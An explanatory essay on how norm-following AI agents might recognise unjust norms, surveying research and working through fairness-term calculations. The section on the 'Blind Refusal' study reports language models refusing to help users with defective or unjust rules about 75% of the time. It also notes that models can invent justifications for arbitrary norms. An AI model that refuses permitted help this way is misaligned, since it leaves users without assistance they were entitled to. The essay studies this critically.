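An agent rewarded for complying with norms would do less damage if it could recognise unjust norms and decline to follow them. But an unjust norm and an arbitrary one can look the same to an observer. In an office where everyone wears dark shoes and the women make the coffee, a newcomer would see people follow both customs every day and colleagues frown at anyone who didn't. Watching for longer would not reveal that one custom is harmless and the other unfair. The newcomer needs a standard of fairness from another source, and researchers disagree about who should supply it.

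### Norms as facts about a group

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues against the way developers usually try to give models people's values. They ask people which of two answers is better, or write principles down, and then train a model on the result. Hadfield thinks this misunderstands what norms are. A norm is an equilibrium of a group, a pattern that lasts because members act on what they expect one another to do and punish. It can shift quickly when behaviour shifts, as norms about wearing masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a model trained on last year's answers would then be out of date. Hadfield would rather give agents normative competence, the ability to enter any community and work out what it accepts and punishes.

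Hadfield also has a political reason, which is that it is "fundamentally undemocratic" for researchers to pick good values and put them into everyone's systems. Hadfield accepts that terrible communities exist but calls this "the human problem", which people have to solve through their own institutions, including everyday argument, courts and legislatures. Hadfield asks whether people would want AI agents to boycott a company that discriminates by race in hiring, and leaves that for society to decide.

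Under this position, an agent can still have grounds to reject an unjust norm, because it usually belongs to several communities at once. The research institute's agents, which give visitors four hours of computer time and staff ten, also work under the institute's policies and the country's laws. If those forbid treating visitors worse than staff, an agent aligned with them has a reason to reject the four-hour rule without a designer having to choose a value for it. But this helps only where the wider institutions are better than the group, and sometimes they enforce the injustice themselves, as courts did where slavery was legal.

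Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a theory on a similar view. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people behave differently with friends, family and colleagues, and asks what makes an action appropriate in each setting. They developed their answer further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They argue that people decide how to act mainly by completing patterns, much as a language model does, rather than by weighing costs and benefits. To complete the pattern, people work out what someone like them usually does in that situation.

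In one example, a hungry woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana, and eats the apple because she likes apples. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it, she probably takes the banana instead. Remembering that apples are forbidden has the same effect, but she also recalls the ban in many other situations, and she never has to ask whether it makes sense.

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a behaviour is a norm when people conventionally approve of it or punish its opposite, even among strangers. They state that "there is no requirement for conventions and norms to be fair or efficient". They also conjecture that newcomers will adopt whatever norms a population already has, as most of the models in Chen's points game did.

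Their theory also suggests that some norms are harder to question than others. People can state explicit norms, such as laws, and argue about them. They follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to state them. In a language model, explicit norms would correspond to text in the context window and implicit norms to patterns in the weights. Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms change through repetition, not argument. If so, an agent that absorbed an unjust norm in training might respond to criticism by inventing reasons for the norm.

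Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour is not always good. In a passage on "pathological appropriateness", they write that two people dividing a cake will usually feel that some fair division is appropriate, but that appropriateness and fairness often diverge. Slavery, for example, was once considered appropriate. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and colleagues, which found that people asked women more often than men to do necessary but unrewarding tasks at work, and that women volunteered and agreed more often. A norm against discussing politics can also keep people from learning how unpopular an authoritarian government is.

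Even so, they reject the search for a universal standard. They write that no "view from nowhere" neatly maps what is appropriate onto what is good. They think societies are held together by ways of settling conflicts rather than by shared deep values. An attempt to align AI with the right values may therefore end with one group imposing its values on others.

The theory explains well why unjust norms feel normal to the people who follow them, but it does little to help an agent recognise them. An agent in a slave-owning society that asked what someone in its position normally does would have helped to catch runaways. Leibo and colleagues point out that appropriateness can also drive reform, because reformers often appeal to people's sense of who they are. That explains how a norm can end, but an agent would still need to know which reformers to listen to.

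### From what people do to what they ought to do

Woodgate and colleagues' objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" also applies to methods other than copying the majority's behaviour. Other researchers have built agents that learn norms from experts' behaviour, majority votes, or people's preferences among values. Each method starts from a fact about a society, and if the society is unjust, its experts, votes and preferences may all reflect that. Woodgate and colleagues don't think maximising total welfare is enough either, because a large gain for the majority can outweigh unfair treatment of a minority. They want a principle that philosophers have defended by argument and that does not depend on any particular situation. They choose maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls advanced in 1958, and build it into their agents' rewards.

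But someone still has to choose Rawls's maximin principle. A utilitarian would choose a different one, and a company that built maximin into its agents would be doing what Hadfield calls undemocratic. Both sides accept that a society's norms can be unjust, but they disagree about whether a designer may treat a norm as unjust before the society does.

Leaving the judgement to society is not neutral, however, because an agent that enforces local norms adds to the power of whoever those norms already favour. If designers set the standard instead, a model used in thousands of communities would repeat their mistakes in all of them.

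Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. Cheshire Calhoun describes one kind of responsible person, who knows the local norms, is disposed to comply with them and trusts others to do the same. Calhoun acknowledges that this account assumes the norms are good. Holroyd and Jones (2026), in *Responsibly Navigating Social Practices*, argue that the account leaves out too much of what responsible people do. They propose "norm-responsive responsibility", a disposition to comply with, negotiate, contest or resist a norm, depending on how one assesses the practice.

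One of Holroyd and Jones's examples is a party at a university department. Academic events start on time, friends' parties start late, and the host might welcome a guest who comes early to help. A guest who knows all three norms still cannot follow them all. None of these norms is unjust, and the guests only need to signal to one another which ones apply. The other example is separate public toilets for men and women, which Holroyd and Jones consider exclusionary. They quote the philosopher Lori Watson, a woman whom most strangers take for a man. In the women's toilets she faces shouting and alarm, and in the men's she fears that somebody will notice her. She understands the norms but has no easy way to comply with them. An agent that treated every failure to comply as ignorance or defiance would misjudge her.

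Holroyd and Jones take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger the idea that people take part in many practices at once and can use the norms of one to criticise another. An agent could do the same without an outside standard. If the seven agents at the institute choose whose work to publish on merit alone, but hand out computer time by status, a newcomer could notice the mismatch and ask about it. This would not work in a group whose norms are all unjust in the same way. Holroyd and Jones are also writing about people and leave the assessment itself to good judgement, whereas an engineer would need something more definite.

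### Three tests on three norms

A consent test checks whether a norm harms people who have not agreed to it. A burden test checks whether it burdens some people more than others without a justification, and an acceptance test checks whether everyone affected could reasonably accept it. The table shows how these tests apply to an office that requires dark shoes, a village where certain families do all the cleaning because their ancestors did, and a town where every household must spend a month's income on a yearly feast.

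| Test | Dark shoes | Inherited cleaning duties | Yearly feast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Passes, since the cost is small and staff knew of the rule when they joined | Fails, since people are born into the duty | Fails for anyone who takes part only to avoid being shunned |
| Burden | Passes | Fails, unless the village has a reason other than ancestry | Passes if a month's income is equally hard for every household to spare |
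| Acceptance | Passes for nearly everyone | Fails, since a rota would get the same cleaning done | Depends on what households get in return, such as help in a bad year |

All three tests separate the shoes from the cleaning duties, but they are less reliable on harder cases. Consent, for example, is hard to observe because people who obey out of fear can look willing. An agent can more easily estimate how hard it would be for them to leave. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a study of how language models respond to bad rules, rates the difficulty of leaving for 19 kinds of authority. It rates leaving a club as easy and leaving a family or a tribe as very hard, so obedience is better evidence of consent in a club. The consent test can also miss unfairness that people go along with. Women who volunteer for unrewarding office work have consented to it in a sense, but the burden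 still falls mostly on women.

The burden test would detect a rule that looks equal on paper but burdens some people more than others, provided the agent compares how the rule affects people and not only what it says. One example from Pattison and colleagues is a housing association that charges the same fee for a $190,000 townhouse as for a $500,000 house, to pay for a pool that only the owners of the expensive houses may use. Another is a dress code that requires "professional attire" and defines it in a way that penalises natural Black hairstyles.

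A norm that harms everyone equally passes the burden test, so the feast would pass even if it left every household in debt. Some unequal burdens are justified, as when only trained staff may handle dangerous chemicals. An agent therefore has to judge the reasons for a norm as well as measure its burdens, and the villagers may sincerely offer a bad reason, such as that the cleaning families are used to the work.

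*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how an agent might run something like the acceptance test. The agent would simulate a negotiation among the people affected to find which norms they would agree to, or consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the village, a member of a cleaning family could object to the current norm because a rota would spread the work. The other families could object to a rota because they would lose free time, but their complaint is weaker because each would do only an ordinary share.

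Such a simulation is only as accurate as the agent's idea of what people would accept. An agent that learned about Saudi families from what men there said in public would have underestimated support for women's employment, just as the men in Riyadh did. People who grow up under an unjust norm may also accept it sincerely. The test is therefore about what they could *reasonably* accept, but then the agent has to know what is reasonable, which is close to what it was trying to find out. The agent should ask the people affected when it can, preferably in private.

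These tests concern what a norm requires, but people can apply even a fair requirement unfairly. Suppose everyone at the office wears light shoes in summer, but managers reprimand only the cleaners for it. An agent that learned norms from sanctions, like Vinitsky and colleagues' agent, would learn to reprimand cleaners. To notice the problem, it would have to compare the people who were punished with those who did the same thing and were not.

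### Two ways of being wrong

An agent that uses these tests will sometimes obey an unjust norm and sometimes override a harmless custom. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that a norm is unjust. If the norm is unjust, obeying it does harm H. If it is harmless, overriding it does damage D. Overriding then has the lower expected cost when p · H > (1 − p) · D, which is the same as

p > D / (D + H).

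For the cleaning duties, H might be 9 and D might be 1, so the agent should stop following them once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that they are unjust. For the shoes, H might be 1 and D might be 3, which raises the threshold to 75%. An agent that is equally unsure about both norms can therefore be right to comply with one and resist the other.

People disagree about how large D is. Pattison and colleagues count arbitrariness alone as a defect in a rule. They think, for example, that employees may justifiably break a workplace ban on the colour red that has no safety or branding reason. Researchers who study silly rules would put D higher, because members can learn from a pointless rule whether their group enforces its rules at all. A custom may also have a use that nobody knows about. Leibo and colleagues mention religious rules about food and hygiene that may have protected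 people from disease long before anyone understood why. People may also value a ritual for its own sake, which an outsider can easily miss.

The formula leaves out the responses between obeying and overriding. An agent can ask why a norm exists, comply while objecting, or refer the matter to a person. It can also comply with a norm but refuse to enforce it. If refusing to punish does 0.1 units of harm to the group when the norm is harmless and prevents 1 unit of harm when it is unjust, the agent should stop punishing once p exceeds about 9%. It could then wear dark shoes without criticizing anyone who doesn't. A group that punishes non-punishers would make refusal harder, but an agent that refused would still do less to keep the norm in place.

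### Helping people who face bad rules

Pattison and colleagues tested whether language models treat bad rules differently from good ones. They used 1,290 invented cases in which a user describes a situation and asks for help doing something that a rule prohibits. In about a sixth of the cases the rule is just and properly applied, and a good assistant should decline. The other rules have one of four kinds of problem:

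- The authority had no right to make the rule. A city council, for example, tries to regulate how online shops ship goods between states.
- The content is indefensible. A town makes residents sort their recycling into five categories, although it has no recycling plant and everything goes to the same landfill.
- The authority applies the rule unfairly. It fines one street vendor for having no permit and ignores dozens of others on the same block.
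- The rule is sound, but the user has a good reason to be an exception. A park bans vehicles, and a parent wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair.

A language model wrote the cases, and automated checks kept only those whose injustice would be immediately obvious, without argument, to a politically moderate, impartial person. This makes the test fair to the models, since they only had to recognise clear cases. But it also bases the standard on present-day opinion, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Woodgate and colleagues warn about. A moderate person in a slave-owning society might have rejected the cases about slavery as too debatable.

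The researchers gave the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 judged each answer without being told which model had written it. The models declined to help 95.8% of the time when the rule was just and 75.4% of the time when it was defective, so they did distinguish between the two, but only by about 20 percentage points.

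The risk of misuse explains some of these refusals. More than half of the requests about defective rules asked for information that could be misused, such as how to get around a security system. When Pattison and colleagues excluded these, the models still declined 59.6% of the remaining requests. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user had a good reason to be exempt (22.7%).

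The models considered whether a defect undermined the rule in 57.5% of the cases with defective rules, compared with 4.5% of the cases with just ones. Among the answers that declined to help with a defective rule, 56.5% had considered the defect. These figures are probably too high, because human reviewers found that the judge too readily credited models with engaging with a defect. Still, a lack of moral understanding cannot fully explain the refusals, since many models could identify the problem and declined anyway.

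The models differed more in how often they helped than in how well they told defective rules from just ones. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests to get around defective rules, and extra reasoning made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to get around just rules. Pattison and colleagues thought that Claude and Gemini did best, although no model often helped people get around defective rules while rarely helping them get around just ones. Models released since then may behave differently.

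The study probably makes the models look more deferential than they are. It counts an answer as declining to help if the user still cannot do what they asked, even if the model offers alternatives or suggests a legal route. An answer that told a tenant to challenge a discriminatory housing rule in court would be counted this way, although contesting a rule is one of the responses Holroyd and Jones recommend. A model can also reasonably be more cautious about helping a stranger break a rule than about breaking one itself, because it has heard only one side.

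*Blind Refusal* studies deference to rules, and it does not show whether a model would conform to an unjust group. The models were not part of a group, nobody would have punished them for helping, and the user pointed out the facts that made the rule unjust. An agent that joins a group may have nobody to point out such facts, just as the newcomer at the institute would receive no message saying that the four-hour rule is unfair. The newcomer would have to notice that visitors get less time, work out that this is a norm and not a coincidence, and only then ask whether the norm is justified.

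### Working out which behaviour is the norm

Language models often fail at the middle step, working out what the norm is. In *Reading the Room*, the established participants in a debate about exam questions share their reasoning with a newcomer only if it follows their hidden rule.

A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using a more capable model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. The researchers then added a separate component that analyzed the group and edited the newcomer's messages before the newcomer sent them. One version rewrote each message to resemble those of established members. Another compared accepted messages with refused ones, and a third tracked what each member seemed to believe about the rule. Newcomers followed the rules much more often with this help,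 but the results varied widely with the kind of rule and the editing model.

The component also picked up members' personal quirks, and its written notes suggest why. In one group the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but individual members also liked to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The notes listed all four as requirements and gave each a purpose. In the notes, the triangle marked secondary points in lists and the two words tagged sentences or paragraphs, but the model had invented these purposes for habits that had none. An agent that invents reasons for using a triangle might also invent them for an unfair division of chores. The burden test would then be of little use, because it depends on the agent noticing when a justification is missing.

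Paying attention to which messages the group refused reduced the copying but did not stop it. A word limit, which meant that copying left less room for anything else, did not stop it either. The researchers suggest that future systems should ask whether the group would still have refused a message if one particular behaviour had been absent. That question would separate enforced rules from quirks. To separate unjust rules from arbitrary ones, an agent would also need to ask who would be better off without the rule.

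Stronger models are better at finding hidden rules, though still unreliable. In the simulated cafés and shops of Li and colleagues, the best of seven language models finished its task without breaking the hidden rule in 55.3% of tests. Higher scores would be useful in care homes, where the researchers imagine robots having to learn unwritten rules. But they define a norm by what a community permits and punishes, and their scoring ignores whether the rule is fair. An agent could earn a perfect score by learning to keep one group of residents out of the common room. A more demanding benchmark would hide a few unjust rules among the arbitrary ones and reward agents that learned all of them but refused to enforce the unjust ones.

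## Which harmful norms would a fairness term resist?

A designer can put a standard of fairness into an agent's objective instead of relying on the agent to recognise unjust norms. An agent with an outcome-based fairness term loses reward whenever a norm makes payoffs less fair, so it complies only if its norm weight φ is high enough to make up for the loss. Whether this protects anyone depends on the fairness term and the kind of harm the norm does. The three examples below are new calculations with made-up numbers. In each one, the group rates following the norm one point higher than breaking it (say +0.5 against −0.5), so complying adds φ to the agent's score.

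### Taking most of the points

Suppose an exploitative norm tells an agent to keep 8 of 10 points and give an outsider 2. The agent could also split the points evenly. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, each point by which the agent is ahead costs it β, so its scores are

following the norm: 8 − 6β + φ

splitting evenly: 5

and it follows the norm when

φ > 6β − 3.

An agent with a β of 0.6 gives in to the norm once φ exceeds 0.6. Even if β is close to 1, the upper limit in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a φ of 3 is enough. If β is below 0.5, the agent takes the 8 points even without a norm, because it values the extra points more than it dislikes the inequality.

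Many people seem to have a β below 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or 0. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 144 estimates of β from 40 articles and found an average of 0.33. An agent with this average aversion to being ahead would therefore not resist this norm at all. However, the formula is only a rough guide to people. It predicts that someone dividing money will keep everything or give half, but many people give something in between.

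Maximin ranks the norm below the even split, because the worst-off person gets 2 points under the norm and 5 under the even split. The payoffs total 10 either way, so an agent that maximized only the total would have no reason to reject the norm.

### Favouring one of two other people

Now suppose an agent on a fixed pay of 10 divides 10 points between two other people. A discriminatory norm tells it to give everything to the one from the favoured category. The penalties for inequity are

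10 and 0: β/2 · (0 + 10) = 5β

5 and 5: β/2 · (5 + 5) = 5β

The penalties are equal because the formula compares the agent with each of the others but not the others with each other. Any φ above zero therefore makes the agent discriminate, however large β is. A term based on the total payoff does not resist the norm, because the total is 20 in both cases. Social value orientation does not resist it either, because it uses only the others' average. Maximin does, because the lowest payoff is 0 under the norm and 5 under the even split.

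If the agent's pay were 4 instead of 10, inequity aversion would weigh against the norm. The penalty would be 3α + 2β for discriminating and only α for splitting evenly, where α is the weight on being behind. But the agent would object mostly because the favoured person had more than it did, and the agent's pay has no bearing on whether the two people deserve equal treatment.

Experiments suggest that people care about more than their own position. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) had students in Berlin choose how much a richer and a poorer person would receive. In the main versions, the choice did not affect the student's own payoff. When one option gave the poorer person the most and also had the largest total, 84% chose it. When these were different options, 37% chose the one that was best for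 the poorer person and 40% chose the one with the largest total.

In another version, inequity aversion favoured taking money from the poorer person to take even more from the richer one. Most students (70%) instead chose the option that gave both people the most. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that concern for the total and for the worst-off explains the choices better than inequity aversion. In a reply, *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) object that the result depends on the participants being economics and business students. It is therefore uncertain how much other people care about the total, but the example shows that inequity aversion can favour a harmful choice.

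### Wasting points together

The third norm is wasteful, and its payoffs are those of the destructive game that Abbink and colleagues ran in Melbourne. Four agents hold 10 points each, and the norm tells them to contribute everything to a common account. Each contributed point returns 0.2 to each of the four. The payoffs depend on how many agents have stopped contributing:

| Agents that have stopped | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each agent that has stopped | Total | Lowest payoff |
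|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 32 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 34 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 40 | 10 |

An agent that stops alone gets 16 points but is then 10 points ahead of each of the others. An inequity-averse agent compares 16 − 10β with 8 + φ, so it keeps contributing when

φ > 8 − 10β.

If β is above 0.8, the agent keeps contributing even without a norm-compliance reward. This threshold is the agent's gain from stopping (8) divided by the gap it would open (10). *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives the same ratio as a threshold for the prisoner's dilemma.

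For lower values of β, inequity aversion still strengthens the norm. An agent with a β of 0 keeps contributing only if φ is above 8, but with a β of 0.6, a φ above 2 is enough. Raising β made the agent harder to recruit into exploitation in the first example, but here it makes the agent less likely to stop wasting points.

Maximin also supports the norm, because the lowest payoff falls from 8 to 6 when one agent stops. It falls again when the second and third agents stop, and recovers only when the fourth does. Of these standards, only the total consistently favours stopping, because it rises at every step.

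Once one agent has stopped contributing, inequity aversion no longer protects the norm. A second agent that keeps contributing has 6 points and is behind the agent that stopped, so its score is 6 − 10α/3 + φ. If it also stops, it has 14 points and its score is 14 − 20β/3. Since β is below 1, stopping is better unless φ is large. Fehr and Schmidt found that under some conditions a single selfish player can cause a whole group of fair-minded players to stop contributing. This effect is a weakness when the common account is useful, but here it would save the group from waste.

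### One agent's move and everyone's move

If all four agents stop at once, each gets 10 points instead of 8 and no agent ends up with less than the others. Every standard then counts against the wasteful norm, including the two that could count in its favor when only one agent stopped. The table shows whether each standard counts for or against the norm. Inequity aversion includes the agent's own payoff, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

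| Norm and alternative | Own payoff | Inequity aversion | Total | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 8 and give 2, or split evenly | For | Against if β > 0.5 | Neutral | Against |
| Give two others 10 and 0, or 5 each | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Against |
| Keep wasting points, or stop alone | Against | For if β > 0.8 | Against | For |
| Keep wasting points, or all stop | Against | Against | Against | Against |

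A reinforcement-learning agent usually learns from the reward it gets when it tries an action while the others carry on as before. If that reward depends on the lowest payoff, the agent learns that being the only one to leave the wasteful norm lowers its reward. It experiences the outcome in which everyone leaves only if the others happen to leave too. The norm then becomes entrenched even though every agent's fairness term ranks that outcome higher.

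One way to avoid this is to have the agent consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Nunnari and Pozzi mention a version of the inequity-aversion model that adds this concern, which economists call Kantian morality. Suppose an agent gives a weight of κ to what it would earn if everyone did the same, and 1 − κ to what it would earn if the others kept contributing. Contributing is then worth 8 and stopping is worth 16 − 6κ, which is at least 10. The agent therefore favours stopping whatever κ is, but if it stops while the others keep contributing, it takes 2 points from each of them.

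*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how to train a language model on a moral preference. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the best choices in a simple game, which they calculated using the *homo moralis* model from behavioural economics. The model's Kantian element gives weight to what would happen if everyone made the same choice. An agent trained this way might still accept exploitation. If everyone kept 8 points when dividing and received 2 when someone else divided, they would average 5 over equal turns in each role, the same as under an even split. The uneven split would therefore pass the Kantian test, although in reality the same people may always be the outsiders who receive 2.

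A designer could also combine the total with maximin. Suppose the agent ignores its own payoff and gives a weight of w to the lowest payoff and 1 − w to the total. It then opposes the exploitative and discriminatory norms at any w above zero, and the wasteful norm if w is below 0.5. With the numbers used here, an agent with a w of 0.4 opposes all three norms, but it gives in to the wasteful norm once φ exceeds 0.4, to the exploitative norm above 1.2 and to the discriminatory norm above 2.

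### What fairness terms did in trained agents

Researchers have trained many agents with fairness terms, mostly to make them cooperate. When Hughes and colleagues adapted inequity aversion to video games in 2018, they calculated agent i's running total at step t as

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is the reward at that step and the factor γλ is below 1. The agent learns to maximise

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

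with both sums running over the N − 1 other agents.

A small β has a large effect because the agent is penalized for the same reward repeatedly. If γλ were 0.95, an apple worth 1 point would add 1 to the running total at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90, for a sum of 20 over time. An agent ahead of everybody else would then lose about 20β for each apple it ate. The best results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, and with that β the penalty would roughly cancel the apple's value.

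The two halves of the formula helped in different games. When apples grew only if somebody cleaned a waterway, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead collected many apples, with two of the five doing much of the cleaning. Disliking being behind did not help in this game. In a game where apples grew back only if players left some uneaten, one agent that disliked being behind was enough to prevent overharvesting, because it fined greedy players. But each fine took 50 points from its target, and the group lost a huge number of points to fines. In a third game, agents that disliked being behind pressed a button to remove a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing.

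Agents that disliked being ahead were also easy to exploit, and cooperation succeeded only when they made up most of the group. One such agent might therefore do little good in a group that exploits others, since its restraint would leave more for the rest to take.

Concern for others can also leave a group very unequal. In the apple-harvesting game, McKee and colleagues studied populations of altruistic agents, which preferred all the reward to go to others. These populations had an equality score of 0.29, where 1 means that everyone earns the same, while selfish populations scored 0.90. Most of the altruistic agents had specialised in helping the group, while a few took the rewards.

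Populations that aimed for equal rewards shared the apples almost equally in that game, with a score of 0.97, but in the cleaning game they collected only about one apple's worth of reward in total. Social value orientation measures only the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' average, so agents can meet their target while everyone is poor. Populations with a mixture of targets, most of them strongly altruistic, earned about 1,940 in total, with an equality score of 0.87.

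Two studies from 2026 show that such problems persist in newer agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents on the cleaning game. The most productive group, whose agents gained when the others' average reward rose, collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group with a form of inequity aversion produced about 12% less, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

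Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when agents differ in what they can earn. In their version of the apple game, five agents got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. With inequity aversion as the fairness term, the low earners stopped moving because they fell behind however hard they worked, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation as the fairness term, the low earners shot the high earners out of the game to narrow the gap, even though the high earners had done nothing wrong.

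None of these experiments rewarded agents for following a harmful norm, so they cannot show how strong an incentive a fairness term could overcome. The same term can lead agents to divide work fairly in one game and to fight in another. Its effect also depends heavily on details that the one-step examples leave out, such as how quickly past rewards stop affecting the agent.

### Knowing what others receive

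An agent can act on a fairness term only if it knows how others are doing. Hughes and colleagues showed every agent everyone's running total, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible outside one. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' welfare with concern for equality, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that it still requires access to other agents' rewards.

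Mohamed and colleagues replaced this access with an estimate of other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same method to predict another agent's reward from what that agent sees and does. If an agent has learned that eating an apple is worth a point, it will assume that others also get a point when they eat one. One version also estimates the future reward that an agent in the other's position can expect.

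In the cleaning game, inequity-averse agents that used this version produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. The researchers think true rewards can mislead an inequity-averse agent, because at the moment an agent eats an apple, it seems much better off than one cleaning the waterway, even though the cleaning will soon give the cleaner apples too. When the researchers combined true rewards with a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating.

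During training, the method still gives every agent all the others' observations and actions. When each agent could see only part of the map, the estimate of future earnings became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The method also assumes that others value things as the agent does, so an agent that gets nothing out of computer time would conclude that visitors lose nothing by having less of it.

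An agent could also infer what others want from their behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a method for estimating both what each agent values and how much it cares about others. The method assumes that agents act nearly optimally for their own aims, so it could give wrong estimates for people who do unpleasant work out of fear. It also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, so it cannot represent one that cares about insiders but not outsiders. It would therefore need changes before it could be used to detect discrimination.

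Demir and colleagues let agents that meet tell each other how they and others are doing. This spreads information without a central record, but an agent excluded from the group's meetings might not appear in anyone's estimates. Agents could also learn to understate their earnings if looking poor brought them better treatment.

### Deciding whose payoffs count

Even an agent that knows everyone's payoffs exactly still needs a rule for whose payoffs to compare. Fehr and Schmidt treated this as a question about how people behave. For an artificial agent, a designer has to choose the rule, and copying how people choose would bring their favouritism into the fairness term.

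Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, measured this favouritism after dividing participants into groups. When matched with someone from their own group, participants who were ahead showed 47% more concern for the other person, and those who were behind showed 93% less envy. An agent that copied the first difference and had a β of 0.6 towards insiders would have a β of about 0.41 towards outsiders. In the 10-point example, it would exploit an insider only if its norm weight were above 0.6, but it would exploit an outsider without any norm.

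Leaving outsiders out of the comparison is worse than giving them less weight. If four insiders follow the exploitative norm, each keeps 8 points and gives a different outsider 2. An insider that splits evenly instead falls 3 points behind the other insiders. If it compares itself only with them, it loses 3 points plus 3α in envy, so the fairness term makes it more willing to exploit.

Adding the four outsiders to the comparison does not solve the problem. With all eight people included, the scores before any norm-compliance reward are

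keeping 8: 8 − 24β/7

splitting evenly: 5 − 9α/7 − 9β/7

If α and β are both 0.6, keeping 8 points scores about 5.9 and splitting evenly scores about 3.5. Keeping 8 points scores higher for every combination Fehr and Schmidt allow, since they assume β is below 1 and no larger than α. Inequity aversion could resist exploitation when there were only two people, but here the agent also compares itself with three insiders who have 8 points.

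Maximin fails in this group too. One fair agent raises its own outsider from 2 points to 5, but the other three outsiders still have 2, so the lowest payoff does not change. Nash welfare, which Mohamed and colleagues use to evaluate their groups, would reflect the improvement because it is based on the geometric mean of the payoffs and so responds to every poor member. Replacing payoffs of 8 and 2 with 5 and 5 raises their product from 16 to 25, so the geometric mean of the whole group rises. A fairness term based on Nash welfare would still discourage an agent from abandoning the wasteful norm by itself, because the product of the four payoffs would fall from 4,096 to 3,456.

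Designers must also decide which differences to treat as unfair. To stop low earners from giving up or attacking others, Demir and colleagues compared each agent's running total with the lowest and highest it had reached so far:

(current total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

They also allowed some agents to have a stronger fairness term than others. With these changes, low earners and high earners both learned to cooperate in the apple game, and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. This makes sense when the difference is a fixed feature of the task.

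The same correction could hide discrimination. Suppose a visitor at the research institute has never had more than four hours of computer time, and a staff member has never had more than ten. If the visitor now has four hours and the staff member has ten, both score 1, and the agent detects no inequality. To avoid this, a designer would have to measure visitors against what they could receive without the norm, which requires deciding beforehand how much of the difference the norm caused.

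## How can norm-following and fairness be combined in one agent?

An agent with a hybrid objective considers both what its group approves of and how fairly benefits and burdens are distributed. These considerations often favor the same action because many norms are fair. When they conflict, the agent's choice depends on how its designer combined them. The worked examples of harmful norms all used a weighted sum, but there are at least three other ways to combine them.

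| Design | What the agent does when norm and fairness conflict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Takes the action with the higher total score | A large enough norm weight overrides fairness |
| Strict order | Takes the fairer action, however small the difference | Norms matter only when actions are equally fair |
| Gate | Ignores the norm if it fails a fairness test | The test rejects some useful norms by mistake |
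| Prior against harmful norms | Follows the norm only after unusually strong evidence that it exists | The agent misreads groups that do have harmful norms |

### Adding the two together

Take the newcomer at the research institute again, which finishes ten jobs a day by treating visitors equally (rated −0.5) and eight by giving them four hours (rated +0.5). Suppose a designer adds a maximin term that pays it λ for every hour that the worst-off user receives. The scores are then

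equal treatment: 10 − 0.5φ + 10λ

the group's way: 8 + 0.5φ + 4λ

and the newcomer follows the group when

φ > 2 + 6λ.

A larger λ raises this threshold but cannot remove it. The same is true of any fairness term with an upper and a lower limit. If the fairness term can differ by at most B between two actions, and the agent's other rewards by at most A, then an action that the group rates ΔN higher wins whenever

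φ · ΔN > A + B.

Computer time at the institute runs from zero to ten hours, so B is 10λ. If following the group's norm always meant getting two fewer jobs done, a newcomer with φ above 2 + 10λ would follow even a norm of giving visitors no time.

A fairness term with no lower limit does better against extreme norms. If the designer sets the fairness term to λ times the logarithm of the worst-off user's hours, the penalty grows without bound as those hours approach zero. But with λ = 1 and φ = 5, the newcomer would refuse only norms that left visitors less than about half an hour.

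Sums can also hide a bad score on one component behind a good score on another, so *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) compares a weighted sum with a product. An agent that scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for restraint gets 0.74 from a sum that gives comfort 80% of the weight, but 0.09 from a product.

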